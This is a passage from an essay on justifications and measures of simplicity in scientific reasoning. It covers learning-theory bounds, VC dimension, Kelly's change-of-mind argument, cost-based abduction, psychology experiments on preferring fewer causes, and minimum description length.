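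This answers the problem, but it also reduces what the criterion can justify. A scientist who chose a family of bumpy curves before the experiment has met the requirement as well as one who chose straight lines. Sterkenburg accepts that we cannot derive general advice to prefer a straight line to a parabola when both fit equally well. He also mentions Norton's complaint that Akaike's criterion depends on the factual assumption that some hypothesis in the model under test generated the data.

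Mendel's experiments with peas show that it isn't always obvious what counts as specifying a hypothesis in advance. Across seven traits, the ratio of dominant to recessive forms averaged 2.98 to 1, and Mendel concluded that the true ratio was 3 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of how 3 to 1 is simpler than 2.98 to 1, since both hypotheses name a single ratio and have no free parameters. If Mendel had chosen 3 to 1 beforehand, Akaike's criterion would have favoured it over a model that left the ratio open. With the roughly 20,000 seeds and plants he counted, moving from 3 to 2.98 improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.05, far less than the penalty of 1 for the free parameter.

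But Mendel rounded the ratio after seeing the results and before he had a theory to explain them. The best defence of this is that 3 to 1 is one of a few ratios anyone would have listed in advance, whereas a list that included 2.98 to 1 would have needed hundreds of others. Statistical learning theory has an exact way to penalise longer lists.

### An error bound for short codes

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. In one of Sterkenburg's examples, an underwater camera photographs whatever swims past, and a program has to learn from labelled pictures how to recognise a sea bass. A hypothesis is a rule for sorting the pictures. Its training error is the fraction of the labelled pictures it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it will get a new picture wrong. The theory assumes that all the pictures,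 old and new, are independent draws from the same source, but it assumes nothing else about that source.

Before collecting any examples, give each hypothesis a codeword made of zeros and ones, in such a way that no codeword is the beginning of another. Let b be the number of bits in a hypothesis's codeword and n the number of examples. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list satisfies

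true error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number δ limits the risk that the examples are unrepresentative enough to break the guarantee. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin we have to add to the training error is as follows:

| Length of the codeword | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (only one hypothesis) | 0.012 |
| 100 bits | 0.060 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.187 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.589 |

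The last margin is useless, because tossing a coin for each picture would give an error of only 0.5. The other margins can justify choosing a hypothesis that fits the training pictures less well. Suppose that a hypothesis with a 100-bit codeword gets 10% of the training pictures wrong and one with a 1,000-bit codeword gets 2% wrong. We can guarantee that the true error is at most 16% for the first and at most about 21% for the second.

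The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). If we allow each hypothesis's guarantee to fail with probability δ × 2⁻ᵇ, setting this equal to e^(−2nε²) and solving for ε gives the margin in the formula. Because no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2⁻ᵇ for all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most δ.

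The proof holds whichever hypotheses have the short codewords. You could give a one-bit codeword to the rule that a picture shows a sea bass whenever the seventh decimal place of its brightness is odd, and a thousand-bit codeword to a sensible rule about size and shape. The odd-digit rule would then have a margin of just 0.014. It almost certainly would not sort nearly all of the 10,000 pictures correctly, but if it did, you would have good reason to trust it. But you can't look at the pictures first and then give a short codeword to whichever rule fits them, because that is the subfamily problem again.

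People have nevertheless presented results of this kind as a proof of Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper with the same main title, traces the argument to work by Blumer and colleagues in 1987. The argument is weak because the guarantee depends on how few hypotheses have short codewords, and only a few can because there are few short codewords. An arbitrary list of equally many complicated hypotheses would do as well. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already seen this weakness in 1978, when he wrote that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". In 2020 Daniel Herrmann made the same point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects small sets of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

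In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of the razor. The first is that we should prefer simplicity because it is desirable in itself. The second, which he rejected, is that if two hypotheses have the same training error, the simpler one will probably have the lower true error. Under the theory, we can trust a hypothesis if it belongs to a small set picked in advance and, "by good fortune", fits the data closely, but the theory gives no guidance on which small set to pick. Sterkenburg agrees with this criticism but thinks a different argument for simplicity survives it.

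### No free lunch

Domingos also relied on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose three pictures remain unseen. Each may or may not show a sea bass, so there are eight possibilities. Whatever a program predicts for the three pictures, it will make no mistakes in one of the eight cases, one mistake in three cases, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every program therefore averages 1.5 mistakes, the same as guessing. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg (2021) stated the sceptical conclusion that choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error seems to be no better than choosing the one with the highest.

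The average is less alarming than it sounds, because it gives all eight possibilities equal weight. Anyone who thought them equally probable, whatever the labelled pictures showed, would already believe that the past is no guide to the future. But some modern versions of the theorem don't use an average. For every learning program, there are some sources of data on which it does badly while another program does well. Domingos concluded that for every field in which simpler hypotheses are more accurate, there is another in which they are less accurate, so no general argument for the second razor can succeed.

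Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald replied in 2021 that the theorems apply to a program whose assumptions are already built in. Many standard methods, such as minimising training error, instead take a set of hypotheses as an input along with the data. One can prove that, for any suitable set, minimising training error will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the set. There is no such proof for maximising training error. So we can justify minimising training error relative to the set we supply, even though we can't show that any particular set is right for every problem.

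This convincingly explains why some learning methods are better than others despite the theorems. It does not defend the version of the razor that Domingos attacked, because someone still has to choose the set, and the proof applies equally to sets that match the world and sets that don't.

### Small sets of hypotheses

The argument that Sterkenburg thinks survives is about the simplicity of sets of hypotheses, not of individual ones. He measures it by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which every possible labelling matches some hypothesis in the set. For example, the set of hypotheses that divide a page in two with a straight line has a VC dimension of 3. If three dots aren't in a row, there is a line for each of the eight ways to label them with two labels, but no arrangement of four dots allows all sixteen.

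The VC dimension need not match the number of free parameters. The family of curves y = sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because by adjusting α we can separate arbitrarily large collections of suitably placed points. A criterion that counts parameters would rank this family among the simplest, although hardly any pattern of results could refute it.

If a set of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the hypothesis with the lowest training error will probably be close to the best in the set, whatever the source of the data. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no method has this guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants the guarantee should express what they already know about the problem as a set of hypotheses with a low VC dimension.

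If we followed this advice to the extreme, we would choose a set with only one hypothesis and have nothing left to learn. But a small set may contain no good hypothesis. The theory limits only the error we make by choosing badly within the set. To choose a set that contains a good hypothesis, we have to rely on our knowledge of the subject.

In the later paper Sterkenburg tries to help people who don't know how small a set they can afford. Suppose you have a list of 100 sets, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. You could ignore the list and choose the hypothesis with the lowest training error from the largest set. Or you could add a penalty to each hypothesis's training error that depends on the smallest set it belongs to. The guarantees for the two methods have error margins proportional to

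no penalty: √[100 + ln(1/δ)]

with a penalty: √[d + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)]

where d is the VC dimension of the first set that contains the best hypothesis. The term ln 100, about 4.6, is the price of considering 100 sets instead of one.

With δ = 0.05, the penalty makes the margin 44% smaller if the best hypothesis first appears in the 25th set, and only 2% larger if it first appears in the 100th. The penalty improves the guarantee for 95 of the 100 sets. You gain a lot if a small set is good enough and lose very little if it isn't, and you don't need an opinion about which is more likely. Grünwald similarly writes that a strategy such as choosing simple models for small samples can be clever or stupid, but not true or false.

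Sterkenburg acknowledges that losing only 2% doesn't help much if the guarantee without a penalty was already too weak to be useful. He replies that you can usually tell from the results whether you were lucky. If the method selects a hypothesis with a low training error from a set early in the list, you have some reason to trust it. If the error is high, or the hypothesis comes from far down the list, you have reason to reconsider the list.

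Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues are less optimistic. In 2022 they compared learning with and without a penalty, and found that the penalty gave a better bound if the truth lay in the simple set and a worse one if it lay in the complicated set. They concluded that the razor can both help and hinder learning. Sterkenburg objects that these are worst-case bounds, which don't determine how the methods will compare in any particular case. He is right, but his own calculation also compares worst-case bounds, so it shows that the penalty protects against bad outcomes with little downside, not that it will improve our predictions.

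The calculation would also come out the same for any other list of sets with the same VC dimensions, including one that started with strange curves and reached straight lines only at the end. It supports having a list and charging more for hypotheses further down it. We still need other grounds for putting straight lines first. (Some large neural networks predict well with enormous numbers of parameters and no explicit penalty, which this theory does not easily explain.)

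### Fewest changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks defences based on prediction miss the point, because the razor should help us find the true theory. He objects that these defences depend on noise in the data and cover only passive prediction. We also use our beliefs to decide what to do, and our actions can change the source of the data. A falling barometer, for instance, is a good predictor of storms, but holding the needle still does not prevent a storm. Sterkenburg accepts these points but regards them as limits on the scope of learning theory rather than mistakes in it.

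Kelly's own defence builds on the idea that preferring simpler hypotheses keeps us from changing our minds more often than necessary. In an example Oliver Schulte gave in 1999, physicists run a series of experiments that might detect a new kind of particle. A detection would prove that the particle exists, but no number of failures would prove that it doesn't, because the next experiment might find it. Schulte asks for a rule that will eventually settle on the truth, whatever that is, and that minimises the maximum number of times it might have to reverse its conclusion.

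One rule is to assume that the particle does not exist until an experiment detects it. A rival rule is to assume that it does exist, and to give up on it after a million failures. The number of reversals depends on what happens:

| What happens | Assume it doesn't exist | Assume it exists for a million failures |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment ever detects it | 0 | 1 |
| Detected within the first million experiments | 1 | 0 |
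| Detected later | 1 | 2 |

The first rule never needs more than one reversal, while the rival may need two. Replacing a million with another number doesn't help the rival. Any rule that starts by assuming the particle exists must eventually drop that assumption if the failures continue, or it would never reach the truth in a world without the particle. A detection may still follow and require a second reversal.

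The table also shows that if the particle exists and is fairly easy to detect, the rival rule is right from the beginning and never has to change. The first rule is better only in the worst case, so someone who thought an early detection very probable could reasonably expect fewer reversals from the rival.

In papers from 2004 and 2007, Kelly extended the argument to theories that posit any number of effects. An effect in this sense may take arbitrarily long to appear, but once it has, no later evidence can remove it. Suppose you are trying to find the degree of a polynomial using increasingly precise measurements. A slight curvature might escape notice for years, but a precise enough measurement would reveal it. The simplest theory compatible with the data posits only the effects found so far.

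Kelly's theorem concerns methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually. Among these, the methods that need the fewest reversals in the worst case accept only the simplest theory compatible with the data, and keep it as long as it remains the simplest. He compares worst cases separately for worlds with no effects, one effect, two effects and so on, because otherwise the number of reversals would have no limit. The reasoning is the same as for the particle. If you adopt a parabola before finding any curvature, you may have to return to the straight line when better measurements still show none, and then go back to the parabola when a tiny curvature appears.

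The theorem does not imply that the simplest theory is true, or even probable, and it does not limit how long it will take to reach the truth. It also doesn't require anyone to accept the simplest theory straight away, because moving from no opinion to an opinion is not a reversal. A physicist who said nothing about the particle for the first million experiments, and then concluded that it did not exist, would also need at most one reversal. The theorem rules out believing in the particle too early, but for now it allows either the razor of silence or the razor of denial, in Sober's terms.

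According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Simon Fitzpatrick objects that it is unclear why reaching the truth in the long run should matter when we want to predict the result of the next experiment. A method that is certain to reach the truth eventually can still give any answer in the short run.

In 2016, Kelly, Konstantin Genin and Hanti Lin accepted that convergence in the long run is too weak a standard by itself, because it is compatible with any conclusion in the short run. But they thought that a guarantee of being right in the short run was too much to ask, so they proposed an intermediate standard, which requires an inquirer to reach the truth with as few reversals as possible and without returning to an opinion they had already rejected. They proved that an inquirer must follow Ockham's razor to avoid such returns. In the example, the rival rule can go from belief in the particle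 to disbelief and back again, whereas the rule that waits for a detection cannot.

This is a good answer to the charge that Kelly's standard does not constrain what we accept now, because an inquirer who violates the razor today risks a reversal of opinion that someone who follows it will avoid. But it does not fully answer Fitzpatrick. A physicist deciding whether to pay for one more experiment needs to know how probable a detection is, and a limit on the number of future reversals does not provide that probability.

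## Can simplicity be measured by counting causes or assumptions?

Doctors and mechanics have an obvious way to measure how simple an explanation is: they can count the things that would have to be wrong. In the 1980s, computer scientists built this measure into programs for automated diagnosis. James Reggia, Dana Nau and Pearl Wang described a covering model in 1983, which Yun Peng and Reggia later developed. You list the possible diseases and write down which symptoms each one can cause. A set of diseases covers a patient's symptoms if every symptom has at least one possible cause in the set. The program then searches for the simplest set that does so. (The search can be very slow, which is a separate problem.)

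Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis doesn't need such a list. It starts from a description of how a device behaves when all its parts work. If the device behaves differently, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure, with all the other parts working, is consistent with what we observed. Boutilier and Becher (1993) describe the preferred explanations in this approach as those that minimise abnormality.

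### Minimal explanations and smallest explanations

Suppose a patient has a rash and a fever. Disease A can cause both, disease B only the rash, and disease C only the fever. Five sets of diseases could explain both symptoms: A alone, B with C, A with B, A with C, and all three together.

An explanation is minimal if removing any part of it would leave some symptoms unexplained. A alone is minimal, and so is B with C, but the other three sets each include at least one unnecessary disease. If we want the fewest assumptions, we must choose A alone. An explanation with the fewest assumptions is always minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more assumptions than one of its rivals. Reiter required only minimality, so his criterion would keep both A and the pair as possible diagnoses.

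Minimality is a reasonable requirement when causes are rare and always produce their effects. If one person in 20 has B, independently of the other diseases, then A with B is 19 times less probable than A without B. Adding B doesn't explain the symptoms any better, because A would already produce both.

The reason no longer applies if a cause is present more often than not, like the defects in the clock example that occurred in 80% of clocks. It can also fail if causes don't always produce their effects. Suppose A causes a rash in only one patient in 100, while B always causes one. Adding B makes the rash 100 times as probable but divides the prior probability by 19, so A with B is about five times as probable as A without it. A program that accepted only minimal explanations would exclude the combination.

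### Charging for improbability

A involves fewer diseases than the pair B and C, but whether it is the better diagnosis depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose A affects one person in 1,000, B and C each affect one in 20, independently of each other, and every disease always produces its symptoms. The prior probability of having both B and C is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, so the pair is 2.5 times as probable as A.

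We can correct the count by charging more for improbable assumptions:

cost in bits = −log₂(probability).

An assumption with a probability of 1/2 counts as one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. B and C count as 4.32 bits each, and A counts as 9.97.

| Explanation | Minimal? | Diseases | Prior probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1/1,000 | 9.97 |
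| B and C | Yes | 2 | 1/400 | 8.64 |
| A and B | No | 2 | 1/20,000 | 14.29 |
| A and C | No | 2 | 1/20,000 | 14.29 |
| A, B and C | No | 3 | 1/400,000 | 18.61 |

The pair is now both the lowest-cost explanation and the most probable one. These figures don't assume that the patient lacks the diseases an explanation doesn't mention. If they did, the odds in favour of the pair would rise slightly, from 2.5:1 to about 2.8:1.

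In cost-based abduction, a program looks for the set of assumptions that explains the evidence at the lowest total cost. Eugene Charniak and Solomon Shimony showed that if the assumptions are independent and each one's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability, this set is also the most probable one, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

Charniak and Shimony's result gives the costs a meaning they had lacked. In 1988 Jerry Hobbs and colleagues proposed weighted abduction, in which programmers assign a weight to each condition of a rule and the program chooses the explanation with the lowest total. Ng and Mooney (1990) objected that it was unclear how to choose the weights, and that programmers could adjust them until the program gave the answer they wanted. With Charniak and Shimony's result, programmers can derive the weights from probabilities, but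 they still have to find the probabilities.

Counting assumptions is the special case in which each one adds the same number of bits. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives the example of an aeroplane that crashes because either its landing system failed or both its wings and its engine failed. If each failure has a probability of 1/1,000, the single failure adds about 10 bits and the double failure about 20, so counting correctly identifies the single failure as the simpler explanation.

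But suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. Johnson and colleagues imagine that the crash and the smoke together would have a probability of only 1/10,000 if the landing system had failed, but would be certain if the wings and engine had both failed. That low probability adds 13.3 bits to the landing-system explanation. Its total is now 23.3 bits, against 19.9 for the double failure, so the double failure is ten times as probable. Counting causes leaves out how probable each explanation makes the evidence.

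Another difficulty is that the number of bits an assumption adds can depend on what else we have assumed. Suppose that half the people with B also have C. C still adds 4.32 bits by itself, but only one bit once we have assumed B, so the pair comes to 5.32 bits instead of 8.64. Treating B and C as independent would make the pair look ten times less probable than it is.

The computer scientist Leake objects instead that these methods choose explanations only by how likely or plausible they are and ignore why someone wants an explanation. A driver whose car won't start may need to know only which part to replace, while the manufacturer needs to know why the part failed. This is a fair point about which explanation to look for, but it is no reason to believe a less probable one.

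### Do people count causes?

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people count causes or calculate probabilities. Students read about Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots, and three invented diseases. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease and a Humel infection cause one each. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. They may have assumed that all three diseases were equally rare, which would make having one disease more probable than having two together.

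Lombrozo therefore told another 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. There were eight versions with different numbers, and 18 people saw each version. These are the results for five of them:

| Odds, one disease against two | Chose one disease |
|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% |

Participants paid attention to the numbers, but more than a third still chose one disease when a pair of diseases was ten times as probable. Lombrozo estimated that the group behaved as if the simpler explanation had a prior probability about four times that of its rival. That is like adding two bits to the code length of the two-disease explanation, beyond what the frequencies justified.

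Most of this preference disappeared when participants didn't have to do the multiplication. In a version where the odds were 2 to 3, Lombrozo told some people directly how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. Her review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes a study in which children aged four to six preferred one cause to two. Adults showed no such preference on the same task, which made the numbers easier to follow. People seem to count causes partly in place of a calculation they find difficult.

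The substitute can also distort what people remember. In a further experiment, participants saw pictures of aliens being tested for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. In the version where the pair was twice as probable, 7% of the aliens had the single disease. Participants who chose the single disease as their explanation estimated 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%.

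### Causes that have causes

These experiments counted every cause in an explanation, but some causes are themselves effects of others. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, use the example of a patient who is tired and losing weight. Insomnia and a loss of appetite would explain these symptoms with two causes. If depression caused both, there are three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. Counting all causes favours the explanation without depression, while counting only the unexplained ones favours the explanation with it.

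Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with invented diseases. In one version, as in the depression example, a single disease could cause two others, which together caused the symptoms. Of the participants who passed the reading checks, 83% chose the explanation with all three diseases. In another version, the symptoms came from one disease that might or might not have been caused by another. Both explanations then contained one unexplained cause, and 44% chose the explanation with both diseases. Someone who counted all causes would have chosen the explanation with fewer diseases in both versions. Only 36 participants remained after exclusions, but the difference between the versions was large.

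A bigger experiment, with 291 participants, tested whether probabilities could account for this. Participants first saw 120 aliens, each marked with the diseases it had. In the version with equal odds, 19 aliens had the root disease, meaning the one that could cause the other two. Of these, 18 also had both of the other diseases. Another 18 aliens had the two other diseases without the root disease. We can work out the costs from these frequencies:

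| | With the root disease | Without the root disease |
|---|---|---|
| Root disease present or absent | 2.66 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Both other diseases, given that | 0.08 bits | 2.49 bits |
| Total | 2.74 bits | 2.74 bits |

Once we assume the root disease, adding the other two barely lowers the explanation's probability, because they nearly always follow from it. This is a good reason to count only unexplained causes, if we have to count at all. But the explanation with fewer unexplained causes is no more probable here, since the totals are equal. Participants still favoured it, as if it had started out with a probability of 0.69. In the version with a single chain of causes, their choices matched the frequencies.

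It is less clear whether this preference is a mistake. Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues modelled key results from these experiments in *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment* and showed that probability alone can explain one form of the preference. For instance, you could reasonably combine what you saw in a brief sample of 120 aliens with a prior belief that separate diseases rarely occur together.

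That kind of defence is harder to apply to a later experiment by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*. They gave 233 adults the prior and the likelihood of each explanation, so participants did not have to estimate them. On 100-point scales, participants still rated the one-disease explanation about 13 points more probable and about 24 points more satisfying than those figures accounted for. When an earlier group had to estimate the priors and likelihoods, the extra was about 28 points on both scales. Giving people the numbers therefore roughly halved the effect of simplicity on judgements of probability but hardly changed its effect on satisfaction. People seem to like simple explanations for reasons that have little to do with how probable they are.

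### When people prefer more causes

Johnson and colleagues argue that people take a larger number of causes as a sign that an explanation has a lower prior but a higher likelihood. They asked one group whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular infection or two other diseases. They asked another group whether an elf with the infection or an elf with both diseases was more likely to develop two symptoms. On a scale from −5 (one cause) to 5 (two causes), the first group's average answer was −2.19 and the second group's was 1.41.

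This predicts that they will be more willing to accept two causes when causes don't always produce their effects. In a second study, the average preference was −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −3.00 and −2.48 when they did so only sometimes. Yet the two explanations had practically equal likelihoods throughout. In one version, for example, the single disease produced both symptoms 80% of the time, while each of the other two produced its own symptom 90% of the time, so together they produced both symptoms 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

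Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found the opposite pattern for likelihoods. Their participants thought one disease was more likely than two to produce both symptoms. A follow-up experiment reproduced both results and traced part of the difference to wording, which affected whether people expected the symptoms to occur together. Evidently, people don't always believe that more causes fit the evidence better.

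The preference also depends on the subject matter. When Johnson and colleagues asked about physical systems, such as patterns in ultraviolet waves, participants thought a single cause more probable in advance, with an average of −1.11. For social systems, such as the strengths of volleyball teams, the average was 0.08, or practically no preference. The difference makes sense if social events usually have more causes, as Lange's warning about simple hypotheses in sociology assumes.

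In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues reported that people sometimes prefer the more complex explanation. The Psychonomic Society's commentary on their paper, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, raises the question of whether simplicity could be a formal rule of reasoning that, like arithmetic, applies whatever the subject matter. The evidence suggests that it isn't, at least when simplicity is measured by the number of causes. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under other conditions. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggest that at least some preferences for complexity reflect reasonable assumptions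 about probability.

### Reading between the lines

Ng and Mooney had already found that counting assumptions fails for programs that interpret stories. Their example is "John was happy. The exam was easy." Most readers infer that John was happy because he did well in the exam. Ng and Mooney's program, ACCEL, used the rules that someone who studies for an easy exam and takes it will succeed, and that success makes people happy. To reach the natural reading, it had to assume that John studied and that he took the exam. But it also had a rule that optimists are happy, so it could explain John's mood with the single assumption that he is an optimist. Counting assumptions therefore favours the wrong reading. Reiter's criterion doesn't help, because both readings are minimal.

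The count also depends on how the programmer writes the rules. Suppose the programmer writes that anyone who takes an easy exam will pass it, and that optimists are happy only if they are also rich. The natural reading now needs one assumption and the optimist reading needs two, which reverses their order even though the story is the same.

Ng and Mooney proposed measuring coherence instead, meaning how well an explanation connects the observations. For every pair of observations, you count the propositions in the explanation that support both of them. An observation counts as supporting itself. You then add up these counts and divide by the number of propositions multiplied by the number of pairs:

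coherence = total number of shared supports / [N × l(l − 1)/2]

where N is the number of propositions, including the observations, and l is the number of observations. The program represents the story as four observations: someone is called John, he is happy, there was an exam, and it was easy. That makes six pairs. The natural reading adds that John studied, took the exam and succeeded, for a total of seven propositions. The existence of the exam helps to explain John's happiness, and so does its being easy, which gives two shared supports. The coherence is 2/(7 × 6), or about 0.048. The optimist reading connects nothing and scores zero. Under the rewritten rules the natural reading scores 2/(6 × 6), or about 0.056, so it still wins.

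Coherence also helps to decide how much detail an explanation should include. From "John went to the supermarket. He put on the uniform", readers infer that John works there. A program that may assume only what the sentences state cannot reach this conclusion. A program that must explain everything as far as its rules allow will also assume that somebody was shopping at the supermarket, to explain why it is a supermarket. ACCEL leaves out this extra assumption because it adds propositions without connecting any observations, which lowers the coherence from 0.0537 to 0.0474.

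ACCEL chose the preferred reading of every text Ng and Mooney tried, but they tried only about half a dozen. More importantly, the measure works because stories are written by people who usually have a reason for mentioning things. Ng and Mooney refer to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to be relevant. If John were happy only because he is an optimist, it would be odd to mention the exam. The optimist reading needs fewer assumptions about John, but it makes the second sentence improbable.

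Nobody arranges a patient's symptoms in this way. In the example with the rash and the fever, disease A supports both symptoms, so its coherence is 1/3, while the coherence of B with C is zero. A therefore scores higher, even though B and C together are 2.5 times as probable. Coherence is a useful guide to what a writer meant, but it would make a poor general measure of how good an explanation is.

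### Counting what exists

A doctor can choose from a list of known diseases, but scientists often have to propose things that nobody has observed, which makes it less obvious what to count. The philosopher David Lewis valued hypotheses that posit few kinds of thing, but he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", the practice of positing few individual things.

The neutrino seems to be a counterexample to Lewis's principle that only the number of kinds matters. Physicists explained the missing half-unit of spin in radioactive decay with one neutrino rather than ten carrying a twentieth of a unit each. Both hypotheses add one kind of particle, so the principle gives no reason to choose between them. Daniel Nolan used this case in 1997 to argue that the number of individual things matters too.

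In 2003 Alan Baker offered an explanation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of why the number of particles a hypothesis posits matters. Physicists in the 1930s were studying many kinds of particle decay, and no experiment had ever found a twentieth of a unit of spin missing. If each decay produces one neutrino, we can explain this by saying that no particle has so little spin. Someone who posits ten neutrinos per decay can't give that explanation and has to add another assumption, such as a law that neutrinos always come in groups of ten. The one-neutrino hypothesis therefore explains more without extra assumptions.

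This is a better reason than a preference for small numbers, but it depends on evidence from other experiments. If physicists had often found a twentieth of a unit missing, the same reasoning would have favoured ten neutrinos. Lina Jansson and Jonathan Tallant extend the approach to cases where the things posited don't simply add up. Several unseen planets could disturb another planet's orbit exactly as one would, but only if their own orbits were arranged in an improbable way. The number of planets again matters because it affects probability. Smaller numbers aren't always right, since an oxygen molecule contains two atoms.

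John Burgess argued that scientists avoid multiplying causal mechanisms, rather than things or kinds of thing. Jonathan Schaffer would count only fundamental entities, and not anything built from them. This is similar to counting only unexplained causes, except that the uncounted items are made of the counted ones instead of being caused by them. Sam Baron and Jonathan Tallant object that Schaffer's principle doesn't match how scientists choose theories.

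Which of two theories is simpler can depend on what we count. Sober's example is the dispute in psychology over whether all our ultimate desires are selfish. The theory that they are posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire than its rival, but it has to attribute more beliefs about causes to people to explain why they help each other. For instance, the explanation may require a parent to believe that neglecting their child would make them feel guilty.

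Both sides can likewise claim parsimony in the dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Sceptics posit fewer abilities, while their opponents need fewer separate explanations. Sober points out that a single process that explains all the experiments may be more complex than any of the separate processes it replaces. He also notes that the sceptics are using the razor of silence, since they deny that the experiments require mind-reading without denying that chimpanzees have it.

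Counting bits shows how either side could have the simpler explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 12 bits to specify the ability to read minds and 3 bits to specify each rule about behaviour. If each experiment needs its own rule, the rules are simpler for three experiments, at 9 bits against 12, but mind-reading is simpler for five, at 12 bits against 15. If one rule could explain several experiments, the sceptics would need fewer rules and so fewer bits.

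Nobody knows the right penalties for these hypotheses. For diseases, we can estimate the penalties by counting patients, but we have no comparable record of how often animals have evolved an ability to read minds. To use the method here, we would need a way to set a hypothesis's penalty without already knowing how probable it is.

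## Can simplicity be measured by the length of a description?

We can count the symbols needed to write down a hypothesis without knowing how probable it is. Length is also a natural measure of elegance, but we need to agree on a code before we can use length as a measure.

A code gives each possible message its own string of zeros and ones. Suppose the weather at some place is sunny half the time, cloudy a quarter of the time, and rainy or snowy an eighth of the time each. An observer could report it with two bits a day, using 00, 01, 10 and 11. It is cheaper to use 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, because the average report then takes

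½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader can split 0100110 into sun, cloud, sun and rain without punctuation. Each codeword is exactly −log₂ p bits long, where p is the probability of that weather.

This works for other probabilities too. In any code of this kind, the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all codewords, where l is the codeword's length, is at most 1. Using the single digit 0 for sun takes up half of that total, so the other codewords have to be longer. The converse, also part of the Kraft inequality, is that a code exists for any list of lengths that meets this condition. Since probabilities add up to 1, we can give an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. (Rounding up to a whole number adds less than one bit, and coding many outcomes together makes even that negligible.) Conversely, we can treat any message with a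 b-bit codeword as having probability 2⁻ᵇ.

### The shortest program

The weather code depends on knowing how often it rains. To measure the complexity of a single object without such frequencies, we can use a programming language as the code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly a print instruction followed by the whole string. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, and a program can use this imbalance to save at most slightly more than a quarter of the length.

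Most sequences of coin tosses can barely be compressed, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 9,990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that saves more than ten bits. A string can still look irregular without being complex. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as you like.

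If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest description, a random string is as complex as a string can be, although it contains no pattern to learn. To choose hypotheses by description length, we therefore have to separate the pattern in the data from the noise. We also need a more limited code than a full programming language, because no program can find the shortest program for every string, and the length of the shortest program for a short string depends heavily on the language.

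### Two parts of a description

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length. In its original form, it recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already knows the hypothesis. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. You could write out every number. It is shorter to write down the formula for falling bodies, then the heights, and then the small amounts by which the measured times differ from the formula.

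Under Bayes' rule, the probability of H given D is proportional to P(H) × P(D given H). If we take logarithms, as we did for diagnoses, the product becomes a sum:

−log₂ [P(H) × P(D given H)] = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D given H).

If we give each item of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, the right-hand side is the total description length. The most probable hypothesis then has the shortest description, and each bit by which its description is shorter than a rival's doubles the odds in its favour.

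For diagnoses, we calculated the bits from how common the diseases were. With description length, we can instead start from a code and calculate the prior as 2^(−L(H)). This gives us the numbers, but choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior, so we still need a reason to think the code is a good one.

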